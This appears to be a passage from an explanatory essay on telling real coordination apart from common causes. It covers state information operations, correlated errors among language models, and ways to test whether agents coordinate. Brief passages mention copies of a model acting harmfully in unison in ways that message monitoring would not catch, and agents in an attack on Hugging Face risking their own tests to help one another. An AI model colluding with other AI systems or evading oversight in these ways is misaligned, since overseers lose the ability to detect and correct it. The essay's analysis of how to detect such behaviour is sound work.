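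Results also depend on what researchers attribute to chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 operations using four assumptions about what could happen by chance. The loosest spread actions evenly over the whole period, which makes any burst of shared activity look suspicious. The strictest drew the times from when people had actually acted on the same post or link, which allows for many people reacting to the same news. Counting each type of action in each operation as a separate case, they found a signal strong enough for practical methods to detect in 84% of cases under the loosest assumption and 36% under the strictest.

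The loose assumption leads to mistaking shared enthusiasm for coordination, but the strict one can hide real coordination. If an operation's own accounts post most of the links to an article, their timing sets the standard for what counts as normal. Iannucci and colleagues also found unusually dense clusters of accounts in nearly every case, including many in which the cluster was not the operation, so finding a cluster is not enough to identify an operation.

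Small coordinated groups are especially hard to detect. Iannucci and colleagues scored each pair of accounts so that independent pairs would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Practical tests can detect a small group of k accounts among n once its pairs average more than about √n/(k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average of about 1, while a group of 20 needs more than 5. The real operations averaged between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on the assumption, so a group of 20 could easily go undetected.

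A dispute over whether states coordinate their online information operations shows why a comparison group matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported strategic interaction among operations from 13 states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added a comparison group of ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts from Qatar and from a joint Egyptian and Emirati operation had seemed connected, but they did not interact significantly more than the ordinary users did. None of the 197 tests found significant evidence of coordination between states.

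That removes most of the reason for believing in a general alliance, but it doesn't prove that no two states cooperated. Pantè and colleagues compared whole groups of accounts, so they could have missed a few that worked together among thousands that didn't. Interaction can also be hostile. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates cut ties with Qatar in 2017, which gave their supporters reason to argue with Qatar's.

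Ordinary political groups can look coordinated too, and sometimes are. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found some of the same patterns in political communities as in state campaigns. It warns that forcing a yes-or-no answer can exaggerate how many accounts belong to a campaign. Volunteers who agree to post at noon are coordinating, but that doesn't mean they are fake or that a government directs them.

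### When AI systems make the same mistakes

The same comparison helps with AI systems, which can agree because of shared training or design. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

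Random picking is a weak baseline, like spreading everyone's posts evenly over time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. The differences between pairs of models are better evidence of a common cause. In the larger group, models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often than other pairs, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The two models may have had something in common that outsiders couldn't see, but it is implausible that they conferred during the test.

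More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern. If it continues, replacing one good model with another will provide less protection than people expect.

Shared mistakes can be dangerous even when nothing is coordinated. Suppose one AI system checks another's work, and each misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults get past both. If the second system misses 60% of the faults that the first one misses, 6% get past both. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker gave credit for wrong answers that it would also have given, which made weaker models look more accurate than they were.

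They also simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' shared errors don't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has fewer places left to try, even though no employer has agreed to exclude anyone.

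Copies of one model could also take the same harmful action in thousands of places at once without communicating. A company that monitored only the messages between them would not detect it.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Messages are the most direct evidence of coordination, especially when one actor asks for something and another then does it. A lack of messages doesn't rule out coordination, because people can agree on a plan in advance and then stay silent. Actors can also post messages without coordinating, as on Moltbook, where many comments went unanswered.

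Division of labour is harder to explain by a common cause than similar behaviour is. Shared training tends to make actors do the same thing, as when Carlini's 16 agents all kept trying to fix the same bug. Coordinated actors can do different things that are useful only in combination. For example, Oak Ridge's uranium was of little use as a weapon without a bomb design from Los Alamos. A program that looks only for similar behaviour could miss this kind of coordination. However, a farmer and a baker also do different jobs that fit together, without anyone having to plan a whole city's bread supply. Division of labour is therefore better evidence of a plan when no market or routine connects the parts.

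Researchers can test whether actors respond to one another by changing what only one of them knows. Suppose two AI agents run on the same model, and a researcher gives one of them a made-up password. If the other agent tries that password, their shared training can't explain it, so the information must have passed between them. Researchers can also block communication and see whether the agents keep behaving alike. Outsiders can rarely do either with a foreign government, though they can look for cases where one department acts on something only another department knew.

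When actors give something up to help each other, that is evidence they care about a shared result and not just their own. Some of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. Rival tobacco companies that kept quiet about the dangers of each other's cigarettes also gave up a chance to win customers, but each may have feared that a warning would hurt its own sales too. AI agents may help each other only because developers trained them to help anyone who asks. A researcher could check this by having an outsider make the same request, with the same risk to the agents. If they refuse the outsider but help each other, general helpfulness doesn't explain the difference.
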